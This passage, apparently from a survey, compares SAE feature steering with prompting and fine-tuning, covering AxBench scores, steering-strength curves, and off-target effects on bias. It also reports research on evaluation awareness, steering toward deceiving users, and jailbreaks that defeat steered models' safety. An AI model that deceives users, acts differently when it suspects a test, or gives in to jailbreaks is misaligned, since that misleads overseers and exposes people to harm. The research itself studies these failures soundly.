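and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. Jørgensen and Hansen, who later used the same scoring, include some sample replies. With an alcohol feature turned up, Gemma 2 9B correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. This got 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. With a China feature turned up, the model answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That got full marks for concept but scored zero overall, because it ignored the question.

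For SAE steering, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on five instructions and reported its score on five others. For prompting, they had a language model write an instruction to include the concept, then put that instruction before the user's request. The fine-tuning methods trained on 72 sample replies that contained the concept. One of them, LoReFT, leaves the weights unchanged and trains a low-rank edit to the activations. Difference in means uses the difference between two average activations as its direction, as Karvonen and Marks did for gender and race. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction per concept for both detecting and steering.

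| Model and layer | Prompting | LoReFT | Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | LoRA | ReFT-r1 | Difference in means | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.701 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.633 | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.714 | 0.641 | 0.509 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.777 | – | 0.602 | 0.630 | 0.322 | 0.191 |
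| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.764 | – | 0.580 | 0.401 | 0.158 | 0.140 |
| Average | 0.894 | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.615 | 0.543 | 0.239 | 0.165 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as SAE features, and LoRA nearly four times as high. ReFT-r1 came fairly close to LoRA, even though it pushes the activations along one direction, as an SAE edit does. So the SAE features scored poorly because the directions chosen using their labels were not very good for steering, not because steering along a single direction is inherently that weak.

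Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept. They measured the probability that a text containing the concept gets a higher score than a text without it, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Features chosen by label scored only 0.695, so many of the labels were poor descriptions. When the researchers instead used labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. This is some of the best evidence that a feature can detect a concept well without being good for steering.

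AxBench measures how well a method adds a topic to a reply, which is a different task from repairing a fault. Prompting adds topics well, as expected, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. It is less reliable for making models fair. When Hoffstedde and colleagues told models to disregard a candidate's gender, the gap between male and female names barely shrank. The comparison between steering and LoRA is more relevant here, because both are still available when prompting fails.

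### Can better selection close the gap?

Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which Neuronpedia generates automatically and which tend to describe individual words rather than broader ideas. If they are right, SAEs that are easier to label should also steer better.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by how well the features' labels predicted which new passages would activate them, and scored steering the same way as AxBench. Kendall's rank coefficient between the two scores was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs steers better about 65% of the time. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token, and there was no sign of it among those with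 520 or more.

Wang and colleagues also report that the correlation vanishes for the features that steer best. They base this on a correlation of −0.07 between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain from better feature selection. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so this is weak evidence that interpretability stops mattering. The study also compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the better-labelled features within one SAE make better controls.

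Arad and colleagues tried to improve the choice of features instead. They reran AxBench on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. SAE steering then scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, which they describe as a two- to threefold improvement over Wu and colleagues' published scores of 0.191 and 0.140. In Arad and colleagues' own run, SAE steering scored 0.293 and 0.387 without the filter, so the filter itself raised the scores by 86% and 21%.

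The rest of the difference may come from how Arad and colleagues scored the replies. They used a different judge model and averaged each of the three ratings over five replies before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each reply first. Suppose one reply contains the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another does the opposite, with 0, 2 and 2. Scored separately, both get zero. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2. For the same ratings, averaging first never gives a lower score than AxBench's method. Arad and colleagues report that filtered SAE features beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31, by 0.470 to 0.401, but the differences in scoring make this comparison unfair.

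Filtering also raises the average by dropping the concepts whose features steer badly. This helps a developer decide whether to trust a particular feature, but it doesn't provide a good feature for a concept that lacks one.

Wang and colleagues propose a selection rule that doesn't need a list of tokens. They take the model's most likely next tokens, average −log p over them, and measure how much this average changes when they turn a feature up. They keep the features that change it most in either direction. With this rule, the steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen 2.5 3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. Selecting by output score reached 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255 on the same models. They report an average advantage of 52.52% over the output score, but these figures imply between 13% and 41%. The rule only finds features that have a large effect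 on the predictions, so someone still has to check that the effect is the wanted one.

Some concepts may not have a single feature. Larger SAEs tend to split a concept across several narrower features. Ronge and colleagues point out that one San Francisco feature in Anthropic's smallest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet corresponds to eleven in the largest. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) examines methods that rank features by how differently they activate on wanted and unwanted outputs, then steer with the top hundred or more at once. In one test, Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from those ranked 51 to 150. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the top 100.

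Their remedy is to add features whose directions are similar to those of the top-ranked ones. In the best case, this raised the success rate at making Llama 2 7B less toxic from 80.8% to 85.3%, but most gains were under two percentage points. SAE features did compare well with the plain difference in average activations. On a sentiment task with Llama 2 7B, the best SAE method succeeded 67% of the time and the plain difference 45%. But a fix that uses a hundred features is much harder to interpret than one that uses a single feature.

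### Jørgensen and Hansen's reply

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal of AxBench, based on a different way of labelling features. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and treated a share above a threshold as a prediction that the post had a given tag. They looked for pairs of features and tags with few false alarms and few misses. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept only the 50 best pairs in each run.

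Steering Gemma 2 9B with these features gave much better results than AxBench had found. On several forums, the average score roughly matched AxBench's score for LoRA, although prompting still did better.

However, the two studies use different concepts. AxBench uses 500 concepts taken from automatic labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen used the Stack Exchange tags that best matched a feature. They also steered at layers 17 and 32 instead of 20 and 31. They took LoRA's score from AxBench instead of training LoRA on the new concepts. They reran prompting, and its score clearly improved, possibly because the simpler labels were easier for the model to understand. LoRA might well have improved for the same reason. So the study shows that SAE features on relatively easy concepts can match LoRA on harder ones, which is a weaker result than matching it on the same concepts.

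Tuning the strength probably explains much less of the gain. Wu and colleagues report that they chose the strength separately for each concept in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen did the same for each feature, but they present this as an important difference because they understood AxBench to have used one strength for all features. They did test each strength on 20 instructions instead of ten, so their choices may have been slightly better.

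Their control experiment is more convincing. They picked 100 features at random, kept the Neuronpedia labels and ran the same tests on them. The scores were largely consistent with AxBench's, so neither the judge nor the clamping procedure can explain the improvement. The features their method selected also steered better than random ones when both sets kept their Neuronpedia labels, which suggests that the method finds better features and also writes better labels.

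More surprisingly, leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. Jørgensen and Hansen's features steered well even though they had been selected almost entirely by what activates them. That seems to contradict AxBench, where better detectors were no better at steering. The results probably differ because Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept on a fixed list, however odd, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts with an excellent match. A feature that responds to nearly every post about baseball and hardly any others may be a better feature than the best available match for an obscure label.

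The judge also makes mistakes. With a feature for ornithology turned up, the model wrote that Walt Disney started life as a plain, mousey-looking bird and grew up among finches, but the judge gave this zero for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen ran a trial with Danish students and found no clear evidence that the judge favours one method over another, though they caution that the sample was small.

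Coverage is probably the biggest remaining problem for developers. Anyone with a few dozen examples can train LoRA on almost any behaviour, but a feature edit requires the SAE to have learned a suitable feature. Neither Arad and colleagues nor Jørgensen and Hansen ran LoRA on the concepts that passed their selection, which would be the fairest test of features at their best. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "an exercise in controlled damage" and do not recommend it for products. They see its value mainly in research, where it can confirm that a feature's label is right.

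### A turn to simpler methods

Google DeepMind made the SAEs that AxBench and both replies used on Gemma 2. Around the start of December 2025, its mechanistic interpretability team announced that over the past year it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models in full to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team said that progress on the more ambitious work, including its own, had been disappointing. It added that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that matter today, which involve large models acting as agents in complex environments and reasoning at length.

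The team now checks its research against concrete tasks, such as predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. It advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, reading the model's written reasoning and probing (training a simple classifier on the activations), and to try more complex ones only when these have failed. However, the summary doesn't mention any SAE feature edit used as a fix in a released model.

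In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, in which plain activation steering worked better than more elaborate techniques. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Steering against it can help testers see how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, which is a different use from repairing a fault for customers.

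Google DeepMind has continued to work on SAEs. It has since released Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and related tools for the Gemma 3 models, which Karne used in a study of Serbian.

To fix the hiring fault, a developer following the team's advice would try an instruction first and then Karvonen and Marks's method. That method worked well enough that the developer could have stopped there without training an SAE.

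## How the effect changes with steering strength

A developer who has found a good feature still has to decide how strongly to steer with it. Researchers study this with a dose-response curve, which plots how often the model shows the intended behaviour at several steering strengths. They usually plot a second curve for the quality of the text.

Increasing the steering strength can overshoot the intended effect. Suppose a model invites women to interviews 5 percentage points more often than men, and steering against its gender direction narrows the gap. At some strength the gap will be zero, and beyond that the model will probably start to favour men. The effect often isn't linear in steering strength, but even if it were, the developer would have to find the strength that closes the gap.

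### The shapes of the curve

In some experiments, the effect grows steadily with steering strength. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steers a model towards seven kinds of question. Stronger steering made the questions fit the intended kind better in all seven cases, but fluency fell at high strengths. In other experiments, the effect levels off because nearly every reply already contains the concept.

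In many cases, the effect rises with steering strength and then falls. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) steers two small Qwen3 models towards refusal. The larger model's refusal rate on unsafe requests peaked at 90% to 95%, then fell to almost zero at higher strengths. Someone who tested the edit only at a high strength would conclude that it had nothing to do with refusal. The effect was evidently still rising at the two clamp values that O'Brien and colleagues used on Phi-3 Mini.

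Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found the same pattern across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from talking like a pirate to deceiving the user. They steered with differences in average activations instead of SAE features. The traits were strongest at low to moderate steering strengths, while coherence and relevance fell towards zero as strength increased. A minority of behaviours, mostly involving formatting, still gained from stronger steering.

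Stronger steering can also make a model switch to a different behaviour. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5 models began to write Chinese words when the researchers steered them more strongly towards an emotion. The words matched the emotion, so a judge that rated only emotional content might well have counted the output as a success.

As steering strength rises, the text eventually breaks down altogether. Larger models are affected too, since *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that uniform steering made Qwen3.6-27B less coherent as the strength rose.

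### Why the curve bends

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain several of these shapes with a simplified model. It turns each text into a vector and multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Steering with strength α then changes the probability of token z to

p(z, α) = p(z, 0) × exp(αM(z)) / S

where S makes the probabilities add up to 1. M(z) measures how strongly the concept favours the token. It is the average log-probability of z after texts that express the concept, minus the average after texts that don't.

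Suppose the concept is joy and there are only three tokens, "table", "happy" and "ecstatic", with M equal to 0, 1 and 2. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Strength α | "table" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 57.4% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% | 97.5% |
| 6 | 0.05% | 2.2% | 97.8% | 99.9% |

As steering toward joy gets stronger, "happy" becomes more likely at first and then less likely, because "ecstatic" gains probability faster. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that nearly every token rises and then falls this way, and that tokens outside the concept peak earlier than those inside it. The total probability of the concept's tokens keeps rising in an S-shaped curve. Scores from a judge asked whether the replies express joy would therefore level off, even though the model was repeating a single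 word.

They also prove that any steering, however weak, makes the simplified model worse at predicting its training text. At small strengths, the increase in loss is proportional to α², so halving the strength cuts the increase to about a quarter. In a real transformer, the loss levels off at very large strengths. The normalisation step rescales the activations, so the steering vector dominates them and the output no longer depends on the prompt.

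Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw these patterns in eleven real language models steered towards concepts such as evil, joy and mathematics. The S-shape had some exceptions, such as when a punctuation mark became the most likely token and the text degenerated. The theory assumes that each concept is a separate set of words and that the direction is a difference between averages. But the arithmetic behind the bump doesn't depend on where the direction came from, so it probably applies roughly to SAE features too.

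### A disclaimer that turns into contemplation

Researchers usually check a feature's label by steering with the feature at one typical strength. If steering has a different kind of effect at other strengths, the label can pass this check and still be wrong at the strength a developer uses.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tested features on a grid. Its columns are steering strengths, and its rows are a single feature, three features together and a random direction. They used public sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for layer 20 of Qwen3 1.7B (about 32,000 features), layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B (about 16,000) and layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B (about 65,000). Only the Llama SAE, made by Goodfire, was trained on activations from the chat model itself. The other two were trained on activations from base models, which had not yet had chat training.

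All three models use a narrow vocabulary when someone asks an open question such as what fascinates them. Qwen, for example, talks about consciousness and the nature of reality. The researchers looked for features that were much more active in these replies than in other replies, such as recipes and instructions for changing a tyre. They labelled one Qwen feature "AI self-disclaimer" because the replies that activated it most strongly often began by denying any personal thoughts or emotions.

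They then asked Qwen eight questions about its identity, such as whether it was sentient, and sampled 12 replies to each question at five steering strengths. They steered by adding directions of unit length. "Intact" replies repeat no five-word sequence and have a reasonably varied vocabulary.

| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
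| Replies flagged by the standard coherence check | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Vocabulary diversity (unsteered = 1) | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Intact replies | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

Turning up the disclaimer feature produced fewer disclaimers, when it should have produced more. At +500, Qwen answered the question about sentience by calling itself "deep in contemplation and introspection". The 0% disclaimer rate at +1,000 means much less, because by then the model was looping on the same contemplative phrases and no reply was intact. Even at +500, only 12 of the 96 replies were intact. Most of the others drifted into repetition, so the evidence for a coherent second behaviour in Qwen is fairly weak.

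The best example is a Gemma feature whose label also mentioned AI disclaimers, together with comparisons to humans. At a strength of −200, the share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, while the share in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. The vocabulary was as varied as usual, and 88.9% of the replies were intact. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the "we" voice as replacing the disclaimer, but the percentages mean that most replies had both. A developer who turned this feature down to get rid of disclaimers would have removed about a third of them and made the model speak as "we" in every reply.

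Two other Qwen features provide a comparison. With the first, labelled as humans creating art, the share of replies containing words from philosophy of mind rose from 0% at −1,000 to 50% without steering and 98.6% at +500, then slipped to 91.7% at +1,000. With the second, labelled as metaphysical questions, the share fell from 51.4% at +500 to 1.4% at +1,000. This apparent inverted U reflects the model breaking down rather than switching to something else, since 88.9% of the replies at +1,000 were word loops or jumbled tokens.

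Part of the disclaimer result may come from a poor label. When the researchers gave the same top texts to two independent copies of Claude Opus 4.7, neither suggested "AI self-disclaimer". Both described introspective reflection on personal thoughts, which is quite close to what Qwen did at +500. However, the steered model also applied its contemplative tone to any subject, including recipes, which these labels did not cover.

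Most of the study's tests use the same six hand-picked prompts, and none of the models has more than 8 billion parameters. The study also doesn't establish how common such switches are. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) suggests that outright reversals are rare. The predicted sign of a feature's effect was right in 753 of 756 cases at a strength of 2 standard deviations, 739 at 5 and 712 at 10. However, checking only the sign could easily miss a change like Gemma's.

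### Three features at once

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suppressed Qwen's disclaimer feature together with one feature for philosophy of mind and one for wonder. Suppressing only one of the three at −500 left recipes and tyre instructions readable. With all three at −500, Qwen titled a recipe "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and filled it with invented codes such as "Vc. 100+".

That comparison isn't quite fair, because the three edits together move the activations further than a single edit does. The three directions are nearly at right angles to each other, and their sum is 1.91 times as long as each one, so the combined edit moves the activations by about 955 units. The researchers therefore compared it with single edits of 1,000 units, one along the philosophy feature and others along 50 random directions. They also tried five other sets of three features, which were active in ordinary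 replies but unrelated to introspection.

| Edit to Qwen | Replies with invented codes | Flagged by the standard check | Vocabulary diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three features, −500 each | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Philosophy feature alone, −1,000 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions, −1,000 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Five other sets of three, −500 each | 0 of 360 | 8.3% to 54.2% | 0.30 to 1.17 |

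Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features can substitute for one another, so the model loses track of the content only when all three are removed. That is plausible, but it rests on seven replies, four of them to the recipe prompt. The random directions also damaged Qwen a lot. They reduced its vocabulary as much as the single feature did, and the standard check flagged more replies with the random directions than with the three features.

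The contrast with random directions is clearer in the other models. In Gemma, turning up three features together led the standard check to flag 58.3% of replies to practical requests, compared with 1.7% for random pushes of about the same length. In Llama, the check flagged 20.8% of replies when three features were suppressed and 0% with random pushes. But suppressing a single Llama feature by the same total amount resulted in 12.5% being flagged, which is too close to 20.8% to distinguish in samples of 24. So some of the damage from combining features may come from pushing further.

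Under either explanation, a company that wants to maintain dozens of feature edits would have to test them together, because the combination could fail even if each edit passed its own tests.

### When broken text passes the checks

The standard coherence check in these experiments flags a reply if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word at least six times in a row, or contains a run of at least 21 identical characters, so text that repeats the same phrases passes. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered the three Qwen features together at +500, the check flagged none of the replies to practical requests, although none was intact and their vocabulary was 35% as diverse as usual.

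Another common approach is to measure how improbable the steered text is under the original model, using the average of −log p over its tokens. Discarding high-scoring text would have removed the interesting replies and kept the broken ones. One feature produced the same few words separated by commas, and this text scored only 1.3 times the normal level because repetition is easy to predict. The contemplative replies scored 6.8 times the normal level.

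This also spoiled the researchers' search for more switches. They ran the 50 top-ranked Qwen features at five strengths, generating 12,000 replies, and applied a rule they had fixed in advance, which picked out only the feature with the commas. The rule missed the contemplative voice they already knew about, partly because it rejected text that was more than twice as surprising as usual.

Vocabulary diversity, the number of different words divided by the total, caught the recycled phrases but can miss other kinds of breakdown. One of the unrelated sets of three features produced text with a more varied vocabulary than the original model's, yet the standard check flagged 54.2% of the replies. Researchers need both kinds of measure, and the thresholds in this study have not been compared with human ratings. Reading a few dozen replies at each strength takes little effort by comparison.

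### One direction for four tasks

In the steering grid, the researchers found features whose effect changed with strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, deliberately constructed such a direction. He used gradient descent to train a single vector that steers a language model toward a different task at each of four lengths, and toward only that task. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment.

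Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer for their own task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated third one. The experiments targeted two ideas that often accompany the linear representation hypothesis, and neither held for his vectors. One is that a longer vector means more of the same concept, and the other is that adding two vectors combines their concepts.

Hewitt's vectors may not be natural features of the model, since he trained them to produce strange behaviour. But he sees no reason to call SAE features or differences between averages more natural. He argues that averages in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd too, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better while preserving text quality. He asks anyone who thinks the distinction is crucial to define "natural" precisely enough to exclude his examples, and accepts that this may be possible.

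AxBench supports Hewitt on performance, since its trained directions steered far better than SAE features did. But a direction can steer well even if the model doesn't use it for anything itself. An SAE learns directions that help it reconstruct activations from real text, whereas Hewitt searched for directions with exactly the property he wanted to demonstrate. Like an image altered to fool a classifier, his result proves that the failure is possible but doesn't indicate how often it happens by accident.

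Hewitt's experiments therefore show that the way language models work doesn't rule out an SAE feature changing its meaning with strength. They don't show that any particular feature does this, and Hewitt accepts that the model may treat some directions linearly. A developer can't assume that halving the strength at which a feature was tested will produce a weaker version of the same effect, or that two features tested separately will combine sensibly.

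The effect of steering may be orderly while the feature's activation stays within its range on real text, because the model's later layers learned to handle those values. Steering often goes beyond this range, as it did in Golden Gate Claude.

### The Eiffel Tower Llama

A strength that works can be harder to find than Anthropic's demonstration suggests. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce the demonstration by steering Llama 3.1 8B towards the Eiffel Tower. He found one clearly suitable feature at layer 15, with a maximum activation of 4.77 in the data used to train the SAE. Anthropic had used five to ten times the maximum, which would be about 25 to 50 here, but almost any strength above 20 produced gibberish.

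The best strength also depended on the prompt. When he asked the model who it was, a strength of 8 made it claim to be a large metal structure, and 11 made it repeat nonsense. When he asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect, and 11 made it clearly mention the tower.

Louapre then tried strengths from 0 to 14 on 50 prompts and scored the responses with AxBench's three ratings. Below 5, the model behaved almost normally. Between 5 and 10, it mentioned the tower more often but followed instructions less well and wrote less fluently, with a fairly abrupt change around 7 to 9. Above 10, the mentions declined and the model produced strings such as "E E E E E". The overall score was highest at 8.5, which is 1.8 times the feature's maximum activation and roughly half the typical length of an activation vector at that layer.

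He tested this strength, the best available, on 400 other prompts. The average ratings, out of 2, were 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of these averages is 1.0, but the overall score, which is the average of each reply's harmonic mean, was only 0.44. A prompt telling the model to mention the tower scored 1.67. A reply with no zeros scores at least 1, so at least 56% of the steered replies got a zero on at least one rating.

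Clamping the feature at 8.5 instead of adding 8.5 units produced more mentions of the Eiffel Tower without making the text less fluent, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found with Gemma. Sampling less randomly and penalising repeated words made the replies more fluent. Steering with two or eight Eiffel Tower features at once was only marginally better than using one. These results cover a single concept in a single model, but anyone who has tried steering by hand will recognise the narrow range.

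### Choosing and reporting a strength

Louapre's search is close to the procedure that Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend. They would first find the largest strength at which the model hasn't clearly degenerated. Signs of degeneration include putting nearly all the probability on a few tokens or ignoring the prompt. Below that maximum, the developer picks the strength that has the greatest effect while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. For a fairness fix, the developer would look for the smallest remaining gap instead of the greatest effect.

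Sometimes no steering strength is acceptable. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) steers models to be more or less willing to act, and accepts only strengths that barely change their ability to tell when they should act. No strength met this condition for one of its sixteen models, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Anthropic, however, found a usable range for its features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

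Steering strengths are easier to compare when reported as a share of the average length of the model's activation vectors. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's main results came at strengths of 500 in Qwen, 200 in Gemma and 10 in Llama, which are all between 26% and 32% of that length. This helps only if researchers specify which tokens they averaged over. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen averaged over the prompt, but the vectors in Qwen's replies are shorter, averaging about 840 units, so the same push of 500 is about 60% of the average length there. The value chosen for a clamp doesn't determine the strength by itself, because the size and even the sign of the push also depend on the feature's current activation.

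A steering strength that works for one feature is a poor guess for another. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measures how strongly each feature has to be turned up before the model reaches a set level of refusal. Features whose directions have many close neighbours in the dictionary needed much less steering, since pushing along one direction also pushes along its neighbours.

*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* argues that many studies of steering either don't measure the loss of performance or measure it in ways that understate it. It recommends running small versions of popular benchmarks and checking how well the steered model predicts good text. Reporting these results across the whole range of strengths, in both directions, would be more useful than reporting them only at the best strength. Steering in a random direction with a vector of the same length would help separate the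 effect of the feature from the effect of disturbing the model.

In a product, a wide range of usable strengths probably matters more than the largest possible effect. Users will send prompts that the developer never tested, and Louapre's two questions show that the same strength can be too much for one prompt and too little for another. A strength that has a slightly weaker effect but still works when raised or lowered by 20% is safer than the one that scores best on a test set.

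## Effects on behaviour that was not the target

A steered model can still write fluently while its answers change on subjects the developer did not mean to affect. Researchers call these changes off-target effects. In its October 2024 bias study, Anthropic got mixed results when it tested whether feature edits cause few off-target effects, even though each edit moves the activations along a single labelled direction.

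### Anthropic's bias study

The researchers chose 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet from the largest SAE. Most had labels about social bias, discrimination or politics, and a few covered other subjects, such as Asian food. The researchers added each feature's direction at steering factors from −20 to 20, throughout the conversation, including the user's question.

The tests of capability were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in general knowledge, and PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research. The tests of bias were BBQ, a question set that covers nine kinds of social bias, and multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

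MMLU accuracy held up fairly well at steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the range was the same for all 29 features. In *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, Durmus et al. (2024) turned up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" and asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse. Without steering, it gave several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At 5, it wrote one ending with "she" and added a comment about nursing as a female-dominated profession. At 12, it wrote about the shortage of men in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence.

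The off-target effects appeared even within the safe range:

| Feature | Behaviour measured | Change as the factor rose from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias | +10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias | +13% |
| Anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| Anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| Immigration | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9% |

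The gender feature affected age bias more than gender bias, although its label doesn't mention age. It also made gender bias worse, which might surprise a developer who turned up "awareness" to make the model fairer. Anthropic suggests that the model may have overemphasised gender.

The immigration result is probably weaker evidence against feature steering than it appears. According to the appendix, the immigration feature responds to the idea of foreigners taking jobs from native workers. That is only one argument about immigration, so the feature may have been a poor choice for changing the model's general stance. The effect of the anti-abortion feature is harder to dismiss, because opposition to abortion and to immigration often go together in American politics, and the model may well have learned the association from its training text.

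Some broad effects were welcome. Turning up a feature for multiple perspectives from 0 to 5 reduced age bias by 17%, disability bias by 7% and the overall BBQ bias score by about 3%, without reducing accuracy. A feature for neutrality and impartiality tended to reduce bias in all nine categories, but slightly lowered accuracy. However, a separate feature for political neutrality raised anti-immigration answers by 24% and anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%. Anthropic treats 50% as neutral on abortion, but a developer who wanted a politically neutral model might not expect such a large shift.

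Prompts had similar side effects. Durmus et al. used prompts that told the model to adopt various views on abortion and did not mention immigration. When the prompt changed from general support for abortion rights to general opposition, anti-abortion answers rose from 12.8% to 83.0%, and anti-immigration answers rose from 16.3% to 51.5%. The side effect was therefore 50% as large as the intended effect, compared with about 43% for the anti-abortion feature. The pattern wasn't entirely consistent, since a prompt for strong support of abortion rights produced 40.9% anti-immigration answers, more than the prompt for general support.

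A model playing someone who opposes abortion may reasonably guess that person's other views. But the similarity suggests that part of the problem comes from associations the model has learned. If so, any method that changes one attitude could change the other.

Anthropic acknowledged that its study covered only 29 features out of millions, relied on multiple-choice questions, and estimated each answer from ten noisy samples. Steering the user's question may also have changed how the model understood it. The researchers concluded that feature steering "may not yet be a reliable way to achieve targeted changes". They did not run the same tests on a fine-tuned model, so the study can't show whether steering or fine-tuning has wider effects on untargeted behaviour.

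### Three kinds of specificity

Anthropic found its side effects by testing every feature on every question set. A developer with a particular fix in mind needs to know where to look. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide the search into three parts:

- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means that it keeps behaviour closely related to the target.
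- Robust specificity means that it keeps this related behaviour under unusual conditions, such as an attack.

For the hiring fix, a general knowledge exam would test general specificity. Questions about heart attack symptoms, where gender matters, would test control specificity, and questions in an unfamiliar style or language would test robust specificity. Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve earlier works on steering and found that two checked related behaviour and none checked it under attack.

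Their own experiment was on over-refusal, in which a model rejects harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as one for instructions on making a realistic prop knife for a play. The steered model should answer these but still refuse to explain how to make a bomb. They compared five ways of finding a steering direction in four chat models with up to 8 billion parameters. For four of the methods, they added refusals of harmful requests to the examples of wanted behaviour. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, finds one direction for mistaken refusals and another for justified ones. It then removes the overlap from the first and projects the result out of the activations.

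They then put jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's safety training, in front of harmful requests. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with two of the methods:

| | Unsteered | Linear probe | Partial orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmless requests that sound dangerous | 84% | 94% | 93% |
| Safety score on harmful requests | 97% | 87% | 94% |
| Safety score on harmful requests with a jailbreak | 55% | 25% | 30% |

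Partial orthogonalisation would have passed most safety checks because it barely affected the model's scores on ordinary harmful requests, general knowledge and arithmetic. However, it nearly halved the model's score under attack. All five methods lowered the score under attack in all four models, by 5 to 30 percentage points.

Goyal and Daumé offer a plausible explanation. They found that when a jailbreak disguises a harmful request, the model's activations lie much closer to those for harmless requests. Steering the model to comply with requests in that region makes it comply with the disguised ones too.

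The experiment left out SAE features because earlier results with them had been poor, and it did not test fine-tuning. A LoRA patch that made the model more willing to answer might weaken its resistance to jailbreaks in the same way. The experiment does show that testing related behaviour on ordinary prompts is not enough. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark that covers nine areas such as refusal, bias and hallucination, also reports that steering one safety behaviour routinely affects others.

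### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, listed 67 behaviours, from conciseness to recognising harmful intent. In each of three models, they found steering directions for about 50 of these behaviours, using differences between average activations. They then measured how steering each behaviour changed all the others, using about 128,000 replies per model.

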